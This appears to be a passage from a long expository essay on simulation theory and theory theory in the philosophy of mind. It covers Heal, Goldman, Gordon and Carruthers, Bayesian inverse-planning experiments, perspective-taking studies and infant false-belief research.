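Stich and Nichols object more generally to blaming the inputs. An imagined situation always differs from the real one in some way, so a determined simulation theorist can explain away any failed prediction. If small differences matter so much, it is also puzzling that everyday predictions usually succeed. Simulation theorists can answer this objection by saying beforehand which features matter and testing whether supplying them improves predictions, as the 2006 study began to do.

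### Heal's restriction and the reply

Heal had two answers to the argument from surprising behaviour. She agreed that ignorance of psychology should not spoil a simulation that has the right inputs and runs smoothly. But she denied that simulations are immune to mistaken beliefs, which can interfere at any stage:

- Before the simulation starts, a predictor who wrongly thinks that a devout Catholic would refuse to work at a certain hospital may give him the wrong pretend beliefs.
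- While it is running, she may decide differently than the target would because she is furious about some files that she wrongly thinks someone has erased.
- When it has finished, she may reject a correct result because a friend who knows the target well expects something else.

Stich and Nichols accepted this and withdrew the claim that simulation is cognitively impenetrable. Neither they nor Heal thinks such interference explains the lottery and mug results, because nobody has identified a belief that would have misled the predictors.

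Heal's main answer is that these are the wrong cases to test. Choosing a lottery ticket doesn't make it more likely to win, and owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug. If choosing or owning something affects the seller's price, it does so without giving the seller a reason, and Heal thinks imagined beliefs and desires usually lack such non-rational effects. If so, we should expect the predictors' mistakes.

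Stich and Nichols reply that Heal's notion of rationality is "suspiciously elastic". Neither Mr Tees nor Mr Crane can change what happened, so it isn't obviously more rational for Mr Tees to be upset. Yet people predict that he will be more upset, and Heal has to count his reaction as rational enough to simulate. She has to say the opposite about people's reactions in the mug case, apparently only because others predict them wrongly.

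Stich and Nichols make the same argument about the Linda puzzle. Linda is 31, single and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal tests, Stich and Nichols found that observers predict this mistake well, though people fail to predict belief perseverance. Stich and Nichols see no reason to call either error more rational than the other.

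Both examples have weaknesses. If people exaggerate how much worse a near miss feels, the Crane and Tees case isn't a clear success for prediction. An observer can also predict the mistake about Linda by reading the description and making the same mistake, without pretending to believe anything. But Heal can't rely much on this second objection, because she counts it as simulation when someone predicts another person's arithmetic by doing the sum.

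The complaint is fair. Heal doesn't say how to tell in advance which steps a simulator can follow, so her restriction fits any experimental result. She could make her claim testable by having one group of people rate how much sense each step makes, then checking whether another group is better at predicting the steps rated more sensible.

Stich and Nichols suggest keeping the restriction and dropping rationality. Perhaps only some mental mechanisms respond to imagined states as well as real ones, and psychologists will have to find out which ones. For example, owning a mug might make people reluctant to part with it in a way that imagining owning it doesn't. Stich and Nichols say this may be the most plausible version of simulation theory so far, but they don't endorse it.

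### What would decide between them

The experiments count against the view that people can run their whole decision-making process off-line, on pretend beliefs and desires, and get the same results as they would with real ones. Because of the doubts about Langer's effect, this conclusion rests more on the evidence from the mugs than on the evidence from the lottery tickets.

Wrong predictions don't show whether theory theory or a restricted version of simulation theory is correct. When people mispredict something, a theory theorist can say that their theory leaves it out, and a simulation theorist can say that the mechanism responsible doesn't respond to imagined inputs. Neither could have said beforehand which predictions would fail. Some errors may be more informative, such as crediting others with one's own knowledge, which someone using herself as a model might well do. But by 1998 Nichols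 and Stich had agreed with Heal that cognitive penetrability is not a useful way to choose between the accounts.

Stich and Nichols suggest studying people with impaired decision-making, as a real version of the thought experiment about a drug that makes someone reckless. If a patient made bizarre choices but predicted other people's choices normally, that would be strong evidence that prediction relies on a separate theory. Poor performance at both would be weaker evidence for simulation, because a problem with memory or attention could also impair both. The evidence for simulation would be stronger if the failures matched in detail, for instance if someone who had become careless only about money also expected other people to be careless only about money.

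## Explaining behaviour, and where theory has to help

Predicting a decision by simulation goes in the same direction as making one, from beliefs and desires to an action. Explaining a decision goes the other way, from an action to the beliefs and desires that led to it. A person can't do this just by running her own decision-making backwards, because many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same action, just as many pairs of numbers add up to seven.

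### Generate and test

Goldman's solution is a procedure called generate-and-test:

1. The observer thinks of beliefs and desires that might have led to the action.
2. She imagines having them and runs her own decision-making mechanism off-line.
3. She compares the resulting decision with what the person actually did.
4. If the two match, she attributes those beliefs and desires to the person. If not, she tries others.

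Spaulding calls this retrodictive simulation and adds that it often works together with prediction. Once the chess player has explained why her opponent pulled back his queen, she can use the same beliefs and desires in a new simulation to predict his next move.

The procedure uses only mechanisms that prediction already needs, because the simulation in step 2 still runs forwards. The difficulty is in step 1. Suppose a man crosses the road. He may want something from the shop on the other side. He may also want to please his dead grandmother and believe that she likes to see people cross roads. An observer who imagines having that desire and belief will decide to cross, so the second explanation passes the test as easily as the first. Indefinitely many other combinations would pass too. Something has to propose a few sensible candidates and rank them, and the simulation itself doesn't do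 that.

### A walk past the near café

Suppose Omar tells his friend Nadia that he is going out for coffee. From her window, she sees him walk past the near café to one ten minutes away. She thinks of three explanations. He may prefer the coffee at the far café, he may believe the near one is closed, or he may have wanted any coffee as quickly as possible and missed the near café because he was daydreaming.

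Before she saw him walk past the near café, Nadia would have given a probability of 0.7 to his just wanting a quick coffee, 0.2 to his preferring the far café, and 0.1 to his believing the near one was closed. She then imagines being in each state of mind. If she preferred the far café, she would usually walk there, though perhaps not in the rain, so she gives the walk a probability of 0.8. If she thought the near one was closed, she might walk on or go without coffee, so she gives it 0.6. If she just wanted a quick coffee, she would hardly ever walk past the near café, so she gives it 0.05.

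She combines the two sets of numbers using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. She multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the walk if that explanation is true, then divides each product by the sum of the three, 0.255.

| Explanation | Probability before the walk | Probability of the walk if the explanation is true | Product | Probability after the walk |
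|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far café | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Believes the near one is closed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Wanted a quick coffee | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.14 |

Nadia can use simulation to estimate how likely Omar's walk would be under each explanation, but not how likely each explanation was before the walk. However vividly she imagines loving the coffee at the far café, she won't learn from this how likely Omar is to love it. The best explanation depends on both kinds of probability. Suppose she had heard that the near café was closing early all week, and had started with probabilities of 0.1 for the preference, 0.3 for the closure and 0.6 for the quick coffee. Her simulations would give the same results as before, but the closure would now be the best explanation, with a probability of 0.62.

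Nobody thinks people do this with decimals. A single simulation also produces a decision, not a probability, so to get something like 0.8 Nadia would have to repeat it with small changes, such as rain or a meeting in half an hour, or notice how strongly she felt inclined to walk. In the simplest version of generate-and-test, she checks only whether her imagined decision matches Omar's. The preference and the closure may both pass that test, and she then has to choose between them on other grounds.

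It is less clear that those other grounds have to be a theory of how minds work. Nadia may know that Omar goes to the far café every Friday, which is a fact about Omar, not a principle of psychology. She may also fall back on her own tastes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theorists hold that people automatically attribute their own current mental states to others unless they notice a relevant difference. This would give her a starting point without any theory, but it isn't simulation either, just as it wasn't when Nichols assumed that Stich shared his belief about Gore.

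Heal could add that Nadia finds candidates by thinking about cafés. She asks herself what would be a good reason to walk past one, and thinks of closed doors and bad coffee. This seems right, and it explains why the dead grandmother never occurs to anyone. But thinking about cafés doesn't show her which of the good reasons people usually act on. General knowledge about people would help her most with that.

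### Inverse planning

Psychologists have turned this kind of reasoning into exact models and compared them with what people say. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start with a model of an agent who moves around a grid towards a goal. Each step costs the agent something, 1 for a straight step and about 1.4 for a diagonal one, until it arrives. It tends to take the cheapest route but sometimes strays:

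P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

An action has a higher value when the agent can expect a smaller total penalty after choosing it, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If one action is better than another by the penalty for one straight step, the agent is about seven times as likely to choose it when β is 2, but less than twice as likely when β is 0.5.

To get from the agent's movements back to its goal, they use Bayes' rule, as Nadia did:

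P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In their first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The experimenters introduced the dots as members of an intelligent alien species. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien reached its goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

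The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. The correlation was 0.82 for a model in which the alien kept one goal throughout, 0.93 when the alien could have a subgoal on the way, and 0.97 when it could occasionally change its mind. But the fourth model, a crude rule that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. All four models made similar predictions for most of the animations, so the high correlations alone are weak evidence that people reason about plans.

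The better evidence comes from a few animations in which the crude rule fails. In these, a wall with a gap stood between the alien and goals A and B. The alien went around the wall, and its latest steps suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. To see this, they had to consider a route the alien didn't take.

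The third experiment in the same paper addresses the problem of too many explanations. An observer can fit any path perfectly by adding enough subgoals. Baker and colleagues therefore give complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a subgoal is worth adding only if it explains a lot. They showed 23 people an alien's routes to a goal and asked which way it would go from a new starting point. People inferred a stop on the way when the detours were long, or when routes from different places passed through the same square. The predictions of the model with subgoals correlated with people's judgements at 0.96.

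*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to false beliefs with a case much like Omar's. A student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck near his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. People who saw this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had believed the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model gives the same answer by estimating beliefs and desires together. It fitted people's judgements less well when the researchers removed the possibility of false beliefs, or the assumption that walking takes effort.

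Others have since applied inverse planning to groups, emotions and agents who make mistakes, as *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) recounts. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses it to infer goals and changing beliefs from a series of actions. However, *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) reports that standard inverse planning matched people's judgements less well as the tasks became more complex. People favoured plans that were easy to predict, though some people did so more than others, and a model with this bias fitted their judgements better.

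In most of these experiments the researchers also did much of step 1 for the participants. The aliens had three marked goals, and the student had three trucks to choose from. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) describes a more lifelike task, in which 60 people watched someone start to rearrange building blocks, but they only had to say which of two finished structures the builder had in mind. Such experiments can show how people weigh explanations, but they show much less about how people think of them, which Nadia has to do without being given a list.

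### Whether inverse planning is simulation or theory

Saxe and her co-authors concluded in 2009 that their inverse planning models were compatible with both theory theory and simulation theory, although Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, had argued from people's mistakes that they don't use their own minds as models of others. Inverse planning looks like theory theory because an observer seems to need a principle that people take efficient means to their ends. She could consult a stored principle of this kind to work out how likely an action is under each goal. But she could also do this without the principle, by running her own planning mechanism off-line with each goal in turn, because her own planning is roughly rational anyway.

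The equations describe what people compute, but not the mechanism they use. Under the combined definition, only the second method is simulation, because it is the only one in which the observer reuses her own planning. Even then, simulation supplies only the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The prior probabilities come from elsewhere, and the observer uses ordinary reasoning to weigh one explanation against another. Inverse planning could therefore support a mixed account, but not one that relies on simulation alone.

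In their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues propose measuring how each observer plans her own routes, then testing whether her habits predict how she interprets other people's. If an observer who always keeps well away from walls is simulating, she should see nothing odd when an alien does the same, while other observers might suspect a detour. A theory theorist could reply that the observer built her theory by watching herself. That reply would be harder to make if her habits had only just changed, as with the drug that makes someone reckless.

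The models may also help explain why students failed to foresee their own prices for the mugs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest that our idea of other minds may be simpler than the minds themselves, just as our everyday idea of physics is simpler than physics. An observer who expected roughly rational behaviour would not expect ownership to raise the price so much. But Heal's restricted version of simulation also predicts this mistake.

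### How mixed accounts divide the work

Many philosophers and psychologists now think that people use both simulation and theory. Stich and Nichols, who wanted to drop the word "simulation", argue that it isn't useful to ask which side is right. The mixed accounts differ in the roles they give theory.

On Goldman's account, theory can suggest and rank candidate explanations, which generate-and-test does not do by itself. The observer's own decision-making still tests them. In Nadia's case, theory would help estimate how likely each explanation was before the walk, and simulation would provide the probability of the walk given each explanation.

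Currie and Ravenscroft think that people sometimes mindread without simulation. If Nadia knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, she can conclude that he is happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that such rules have exceptions, which people readily recognise. Jimmy may not be happy if the dollar is the one his sister has been crying about. Nadia may notice this by putting herself in his place, using simulation to check whether the rule applies, or she might know a second rule about children and their sisters. The reply is strongest when the exceptions are so varied that nobody could have learned a rule for each. Heal doubts that people have a complete theory for the same reason.

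Nichols and Stich allow for simulation in cases like that of Sven and the pasta, but they think we use theory, or stored information about minds, for most other tasks, including finding out what someone wants. If Omar has read that the near café closes on Mondays, and today is Monday, Nadia could simulate his conclusion that it is closed. But she would use her knowledge of people to judge whether he would then walk ten minutes for a coffee.

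Josef Perner, a psychologist who helped to devise the false belief task, at first argued against simulation theory, but by 2005 he and Anton Kühberger were defending a mixed version of it. His earlier commentary, *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, suggests where he would draw the line between simulation and theory. He distinguishes content simulation from attitude simulation, and says that simulation is virtually necessary in some cases but contested, if not impossible, in others. To find out what follows from Omar's belief about Mondays, Nadia has to think about Mondays and closing times, and it is hard to see how she could avoid this. Re-creating his wanting or regretting something is much more controversial. If that is the right place to draw the line, we need theory mainly to work out the effects of having an attitude, and less to work out what follows from its content.

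All four accounts allow that we use general knowledge about people, and that we use our own reasoning to follow someone else's. Goldman disagrees with Nichols and Stich mostly about how we get from what Omar believes and wants to what he decides. The failed predictions about mugs and lottery tickets concern that step, so they are a bigger problem for Goldman than for his opponents.

### What it means to call simulation central

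If mindreading relies so much on theory, simulation theorists have to explain in what sense simulation is still central to it. They could mean that every case of mindreading involves simulation, but Currie and Ravenscroft's example of Jimmy is meant to show that some cases don't. Goldman claims only that mindreading is often based on simulation, and he declines to say how often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers his claim empty for this reason. That is a little harsh, since "smoking often causes cancer" was informative before anyone knew the rate. But a theory theorist who accepts some simulation could agree with Goldman's claim.

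Currie and Ravenscroft suggest judging an ability's importance by what happens when someone lacks it. Simulation would then be central if people who couldn't simulate were much worse at mindreading. This definition is better because researchers can look for such people, although simulation theorists haven't said how much worse they would have to be. It also allows more than one ability to be central. If Nadia couldn't simulate, and had no theory to replace it, she would go on thinking that Omar wanted a quick coffee, because she couldn't tell how badly that fits his walk. If she lacked all background knowledge about people, she might never think of the closure, or might take the explanation about the grandmother seriously.

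Gordon makes the stronger claim that to think of something as having a mind is to think of it as another "I", someone in whose place one could imagine being. A person who couldn't simulate would therefore be unable to think of anyone as having mental states. Even if he is right about the concept, such a person might still deal well with others, using a theory of their inner states to predict and explain what they do without ever thinking of them as subjects.

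### Too few distinct predictions

Simulation theory and theory-theory become harder to tell apart as they borrow more readily from each other. Apperly (2008), in *Beyond Simulation–Theory and Theory–Theory*, complains that behavioural research has produced no clear way to decide between them. He argues that brain scans, which several researchers had claimed could settle the question, have not done so for beliefs and other propositional attitudes, and may never do so. He blames the debate rather than the methods, and recommends that neuroscientists develop more detailed models of their own.

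Nadia's case shows why he has a point. If she explains Omar's walk correctly, both sides can claim that as support. If she explains it wrongly, both can excuse the mistake, as they could with the mugs, and a simulation theorist can now also blame poor candidates.

But the complaint applies mainly to the two theories as wholes. Claims about a single step can have their own consequences, and Apperly's later work moves in this direction by separating the processes of inferring what someone thinks, remembering it and using it. We can divide generate-and-test in the same way. Suppose Nadia took the drug that makes people reckless. If Goldman is right, she should think of much the same explanations for a stranger's dash across a busy road as she did before, but find it easier to believe that he was only in a bit of a hurry.

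## Imagining being someone else, and attributing the result

When Nadia imagines preferring the far café, she is trying to reach a judgement about Omar, not herself. Whether she succeeds depends on whose preference she imagines and how she gets from imagining it to attributing it to him.

Advice such as "put yourself in his place" is ambiguous. Suppose someone wants to know how Mr Tees feels after missing his flight by five minutes. She could do any of these:

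- She could imagine herself in his situation. If she likes airports and is in no hurry, she may imagine shrugging and going to look for lunch.
- She could imagine being Mr Tees in his situation. If he is an anxious man who promised to be home for his daughter's birthday, she tries to take on the anxiety and the promise as well.
- She could imagine Mr Tees from the outside, as a red-faced man arguing at the airline's desk.

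Imagining yourself in another person's situation is self-oriented perspective taking, and imagining being that person is other-oriented perspective taking. Both involve imagining from the inside. Picturing the person sitting at a desk may re-create the experience of seeing them, but not anything they feel.

### How much of the imaginer is left

The standard example of imagining being someone else comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973). He imagines being Napoleon, looking out over the desolation at Austerlitz and vaguely aware of being short and wearing a cockaded hat. This puzzled Williams because we often judge what is possible by what we can imagine, so he seemed to have evidence that he could have been Napoleon, which made no sense to him. He concluded that he had done something more like playing the part of Napoleon than imagining being identical to him. Playing the part involves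 only the real Williams and Napoleon, not a third person who is both.

Zeno Vendler and Richard Wollheim also denied that such imaginings are about identity. Vendler thought he could not imagine that he and Ronald Reagan were one man, because that is patently impossible. Wollheim pointed out that identity is symmetric, whereas imagining being Sultan Mahomet II differs from imagining the Sultan being Wollheim. Ninan, in *Imagination and the Self*, is not persuaded. He borrows Kendall Walton's reply that people imagine the identity together with some of the other person's characteristics. Ninan might imagine that he is Napoleon and commands French armies, or that Napoleon is Ninan and sips coffee while grading logic exams. The identity is the same in both cases, but the characteristics differ.

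If Williams is right that only Napoleon figures in what he imagines, it is hard to say how imagining being Napoleon differs from picturing him at Austerlitz from the outside. Vendler's best-known example, in which he stands on a cliff above some swimmers, helps a little. If a friend tells him to imagine swimming in that water, he imagines the cold, the salty taste and the tug of the current, but if told to imagine *himself* swimming, he could also picture his own scrawny body from the cliff. Dokic and Arcangeli describe the self as implicit when it fixes the point of view without being part of the scene. Napoleon's point of view could likewise shape what Williams imagines without Napoleon being visible in it.

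David Lewis's theory of first-person thought makes this more exact. Lewis held that the content of such a thought is a property, which can be true of one person and false of another in the same world. We can represent a property as a set of triples, each consisting of an individual *i*, a time *t* and a world *w*. The two ways of imagining Napoleon at Austerlitz then have different contents:

- From the inside: all triples in which *i* is Napoleon and is at Austerlitz at *t* in *w*.
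- From the outside: all triples in which Napoleon is at Austerlitz at *t* in *w*, whoever *i* is.

In *A Puzzle About First-Person Imagination*, Weber argues that an account along these lines can respect three intuitions: the imagining concerns the imaginer, the scene doesn't contain her as an extra person, and the scene is possible. Williams's own account leaves out the first-person element. Weber illustrates this with the actor Charles Boyer playing Napoleon. Another actor with the same talent and looks could replace Boyer without changing the pretence, but when Weber imagines being Napoleon, it matters that Weber is the one imagining it.

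When the chess player imagines being her opponent, how much of herself she brings along matters more to her than whether she could have been him. Rouillé (2024), in *How Much of Your Self Do You Need to Imagine Being Someone*, approaches this question through nested imaginings. François Recanati, a French philosopher, could imagine being Napoleon at Austerlitz, or he could imagine being Williams imagining being Napoleon there. In the direct case Napoleon's thoughts will probably be in French, and in the nested case they may be in English. Rouillé concludes that the imaginer is always present through a "cognitive make-up", the abilities and knowledge that she uses to imagine. He compares her to an actor, who lends a character his body. Ian McKellen's protruding ears are visible when he plays Richard III, though they have nothing to do with the plot.

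Rouillé thinks the two imaginings differ in the way Recanati imagines the scene. He therefore rejects the reply that they simply have different contents, with one Napoleon thinking in French and the other in English. Even if he is wrong about that, nested imagining is common in mindreading. The chess player may imagine being her opponent as he imagines being her. If he takes her for a beginner, she has to hold back some of what she knows about chess. But she can't give an imagined grandmaster more skill than she has. Simulation theorists should welcome Rouillé's conclusion, because they also think that imagining being someone else relies on the imaginer's own abilities.

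### Taking on someone else's character

Peter Goldie argued in "Anti-Empathy" (2011) against imagining being another person, though not against imagining oneself in that person's situation. He allowed that imagining being someone else can work in simple cases, when the two people are alike in the relevant respects and the other person is thinking clearly and has no inner conflict. In other cases, he thought, nobody can take on another person's character as a practical standpoint, meaning the standpoint from which that person decides what to do.

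Suppose a confident woman tries to imagine being her shy friend at a party. His shyness affects what he notices and how it strikes him. He hears how loud everyone is and sees how far away the door is, but he doesn't usually think about being shy when he decides what to do. She has to keep his shyness in mind as a fact about him and use it to correct what she would otherwise decide, so she isn't thinking as he does. Goldie also objected that if the friend is torn between staying and leaving, he has to make up his own mind, and she only makes up hers when she settles the question in imagination.

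The objection about conflict barely weakens an account of prediction, because the woman isn't trying to decide for her friend, and her imagined decision can be a good guess about his. The objection about character is more serious. An actor might answer that keeping the shyness in mind is only a stage of rehearsal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes something similar in a case about voting. One candidate seems the obvious choice to us, but we remember things an acquaintance has said, or how she dresses, and try to "get behind" this behaviour until we can imagine choosing the other candidate. In the same way, the woman could stop telling herself that her friend is shy and imagine the strangers as intimidating. This will work only if she knows from her own life what intimidating strangers are like and knows her friend well enough to find the right adjustment.

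Amy Coplan defends other-oriented perspective taking in "Understanding Empathy" (2011). She thinks the self-oriented kind often misleads people when they differ from the target, and can leave them absorbed in their own distress. In her view, to empathise is to simulate another person's experience from their point of view while remaining aware of being a separate person. She accepts that this takes effort, emotional control and often a lot of knowledge about the other person. Goldie's argument shows that the simulation will rarely match the other person's experience exactly, but mindreading doesn't require an exact match. If the woman correctly predicts that her friend will leave early, she has imagined being him well enough for that purpose.

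In "Perspective Taking" (1997), Daniel Batson and two colleagues tested whether the two kinds of imagining have different effects. Students heard what they took to be a radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The experimenters asked a third of them to stay objective, a third to imagine how she felt, and a third to imagine how they would feel in her situation. Those who imagined her feelings mostly felt empathic concern, which includes sympathy and compassion. Those who imagined their own feelings also felt concern, but were more distressed. Claus Lamm, Batson and Jean Decety found a similar difference in 2007 among people watching videos of patients in pain.

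These experiments are good evidence that it matters whether people think about their own feelings or someone else's, but weaker evidence that anyone can imagine *being* someone else. A student told to imagine how the woman felt could have pictured her crying, or used what he knew about people in trouble, without imagining being her. The experimenters also measured what the students felt, not whether they were right about her. A 2020 meta-analysis by William McAuliffe and colleagues found that instructions to imagine either perspective did not significantly increase empathic concern compared with no instructions, while instructions to stay objective reduced it. So some of the difference between listeners told to imagine and those told to stay objective probably comes from the objective group suppressing their concern.

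### From imagining a belief to attributing it

Making a judgement about someone's state of mind takes more than simulating it, even perfectly. Goldman and Gordon disagree about what else the judgement requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their answers by applying both to the same inference. Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching TV. Someone who knows this concludes that Tom believes Fido enjoys watching TV.

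On Goldman's account, she does so in three stages:

1. Simulation: she imagines believing what Tom believes and runs her reasoning off-line, which produces an imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching TV.
2. Introspection: she detects this state in her own mind and classifies it as a belief.
3. Attribution: she judges that Tom has a belief of this kind.

Goldman uses "introspection" to mean a special way of detecting one's own mental states, which works more like perception than inference. The mechanism takes a state's neural properties as input and gives the state's type as output. Here the state is an imagined belief, and the mechanism has to classify it as a belief so that she can attribute one to Tom, even though people can easily tell their imaginings from their beliefs. Goldman could say that the mechanism responds to what real and imagined beliefs have in common, and that something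 else keeps track of which beliefs are hers.

Gordon thinks that someone simulating Tom needs no introspection to find out what he believes. She first recentres, shifting her point of view so that, in imagination, "I" refers to Tom. Within the simulation, it is a fact that all dogs enjoy watching TV. She then uses what Gordon calls the ascent routine to find out whether Tom believes that Fido does. Gordon took the idea from Gareth Evans, who observed that people don't usually look inside themselves to find out what they believe. Someone who wants to know whether she believes that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield asks herself whether Manchester *is* bigger. Similarly, the person simulating Tom asks, within the simulation, whether Fido enjoys watching TV. From Tom's point of view he does, so she concludes that Tom believes it.

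Both accounts give the right answer about Tom. Gordon's is simpler, and it matches how people seem to work out a friend's opinion, by thinking about the subject from the friend's side. Goldman's is more general, because his mechanism could in principle detect any kind of mental state.

### Whether attribution needs a judgement

Gordon makes the bolder claim that, in most everyday cases, someone who has transformed herself in imagination into Mr Tees is already representing Mr Tees's state of mind, without forming any judgement about it. On this view, simulating another person can itself be mindreading.

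Several philosophers, including Heal and Goldman, object that this can't be right. They argue that to represent Tom as believing something, a person has to judge that he believes it, which requires the concept of belief. Imagining that Fido enjoys watching TV is a different mental event from judging that Tom believes it, just as feeling disgust is different from judging that somebody else is disgusted.

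Gordon can reply that the objection assumes what he denies, since it defines mindreading as a kind of judgement. But there is reason to want judgements however we define mindreading. The chess player may have left her knight undefended as a trap. To enjoy her opponent's mistake, she has to keep in mind both that he thinks the knight is free and that it isn't. While she is wholly absorbed in his point of view, she simply takes the knight to be free. She needs to mark that thought as his before she can compare it with what she knows.

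### Carruthers's objections

Simulation theorists also need to explain how people know their own minds. According to *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, this matters so much to them because people need some kind of access to their own mental states to use them in simulations. Carruthers attacks both Goldman's and Gordon's accounts of that access.

If attributing mental states to others depends on introspection, as Goldman thinks, we might expect to find some creatures that can introspect but not mindread, and some people who have lost the ability to read other minds but still introspect normally. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that there is no good evidence of either. He thinks people learn about their own beliefs and desires by turning their mindreading on themselves, so quickly that they don't notice they are interpreting.

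Autism seems the most likely condition in which to find introspection without mindreading, but the evidence is mixed. In a 1997 study by Kazak, Collis and Lewis, autistic children either looked inside a box or didn't, and watched someone else do the same. They were no better at saying whether they themselves knew the contents or were guessing than at saying this about the other person. They may have had trouble with the words "know" and "guess", which would affect their answers about themselves and others equally. In a study by Phillips, Baron-Cohen and Rutter (1998), children fired a toy ray gun at canisters while the experimenters secretly controlled which one fell. Autistic children often said they had meant to hit a canister that they hadn't aimed at, but Russell and Hill (2001) could not reproduce that result.

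Carruthers relies more on the many experiments in which people confidently give false explanations of what they have done. The shoppers who chose among identical pairs of pantyhose are an example, since none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Goldman replies that people sometimes introspect and sometimes interpret themselves. The shoppers' mistake supports him to some extent, because being wrong about *why* they preferred a pair doesn't show that they were wrong about which pair they preferred.

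Carruthers does accept that people can introspect perceptions and mental images. If he is right, Goldman's stages might still explain how someone attributes an experience she has visualised, but they would not explain how she attributes a belief, such as Tom's belief about Fido.

Carruthers objects that Gordon's method is too narrow. Asking "Is it so?" may reveal what Tom believes, but not what he wants, intends, fears or wonders about. If Tom wants Fido to have a walk, asking whether Fido is having a walk gives the wrong answer. Gordon could add other questions, so that someone who has recentred on Tom asks "What shall I do?" to find his intention, or "What would be good?" to find what he wants. That seems reasonable for intentions, since people often learn what they intend by deciding. It works less well for desires, because Tom may want another drink without thinking it would be good.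 Asking about the world also doesn't reveal whether Tom is supposing that Fido is ill or only wondering about it. Carruthers (1996), in *Simulation and self-knowledge*, concludes that simulation may explain some attributions but can't be the basis of our conception of minds.

### Starting from a shared world

In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, published in the philosophy journal *JoLMA*, Gordon (2025) complains that most critics of simulation theory, and many of its supporters, have misunderstood it. They think a simulator first recognises her own mental states and then infers that the other person has similar ones. This is the old argument from analogy, which Gordon thinks is unnecessary and wasteful.

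Gordon proposes that people begin with "agent-neutral coding", using the same information to plan their own actions and to interpret other people's. The brain records that there is a puddle in the path, without marking it as a fact for me or a fact for you. When someone steps to one side, we explain this by the puddle, without needing to mention her belief that there is one. Gordon compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and stores only the differences.

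The observer corrects her simulation when the shared facts don't explain what someone does. Suppose a man looking at his phone walks straight into the puddle. The observer disconnects, or "decouples", the puddle from her simulation of his planning, which amounts to treating him as ignorant of it. To represent a false belief, she also has to add an "as if" fact, such as that the path is dry. In Tom's case, she can keep the fact that Fido is a dog. She doesn't think that all dogs enjoy watching TV, so she adds that as an "as if" fact and reasons from there.

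This changes the relation between self-oriented and other-oriented imagining. Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, distinguishes projecting *onto* someone, which imposes one's own perspective on them, from projecting *into* their perspective. He thinks simulation starts with the first and moves towards the second through successive corrections. If so, the confident woman can work her way into her shy friend's perspective gradually, starting with the party as she finds it and changing whatever doesn't fit his behaviour.

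Gordon argues mainly that his account needs fewer assumptions. A theory theorist could accept his starting point, that people mostly explain actions by facts and mention mental states only as exceptions. Rebecca Saxe, who favours a theory-based account, told him she agrees with it. Gordon answers that she has to add this to her theory as an extra assumption, whereas it follows naturally if people reuse their own planning, which gives his account a modest advantage. He also cites evidence that some animals and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief, while none show the reverse. His account predicts this, because attributing knowledge takes no correction, but theory theorists could equally say that knowledge is the simpler concept.

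The proposal does help with the chess player's trap. She can keep the trap among her own facts and disconnect it from her simulation of her opponent. This explains how she keeps the two points of view apart, but not how she then reaches the explicit thought that he is mistaken.

### Infants and false beliefs

Goldman has come close to Gordon's view in one case. Until 2005, most psychologists thought children could not understand false beliefs before about four, when they begin to pass tasks like Maxi's. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon then tested 15-month-olds without asking them anything. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in a green box. The toy then moved to a yellow box, sometimes in view of the actor and sometimes not, and she reached into one of the boxes. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. When the actor had not seen the toy move, they looked longer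 if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, as though they expected her to search where she had left it.

Goldman and Lucy Jordan (2013) doubt that infants can form judgements about beliefs. They suggest that the infants instead imagine the world from the actor's viewpoint, with the toy still in the green box, and expect her to act accordingly. Children pass the verbal task later because it requires a judgement about what someone believes, and enough self-control to hold back the obvious answer. Goldman and Jordan don't count what the infants do as mindreading, though Gordon could describe it in almost the same words and say that it is.

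The findings have become less secure. In a 2007 study by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra, two-year-olds seemed to look in advance to the place where a person with a false belief would reach. Dora Kampis and colleagues (2021), including Southgate and Csibra, repeated the study with 160 children in two laboratories and found no such effect. Only about half the children looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs, so the method can't show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce the results of four tasks that also measure where people look in advance. They succeeded with one, and that effect disappeared when they controlled for other explanations. Attempts to repeat experiments like Onishi and Baillargeon's, which measure how long infants look, have had mixed results.

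ManyBabies, a large collaboration between infant laboratories, designed a study to test a simpler ability, whether toddlers' eye movements differ when they watch someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't. Toddlers could do this without imagining a false version of events, so success alone would not support Goldman and Jordan. If the infant findings don't hold up, their proposal will have little left to explain. Gordon's starting point depends less on those findings, because it also fits three-year-olds' mistake about Maxi, if children that age can't yet disconnect a shared fact.

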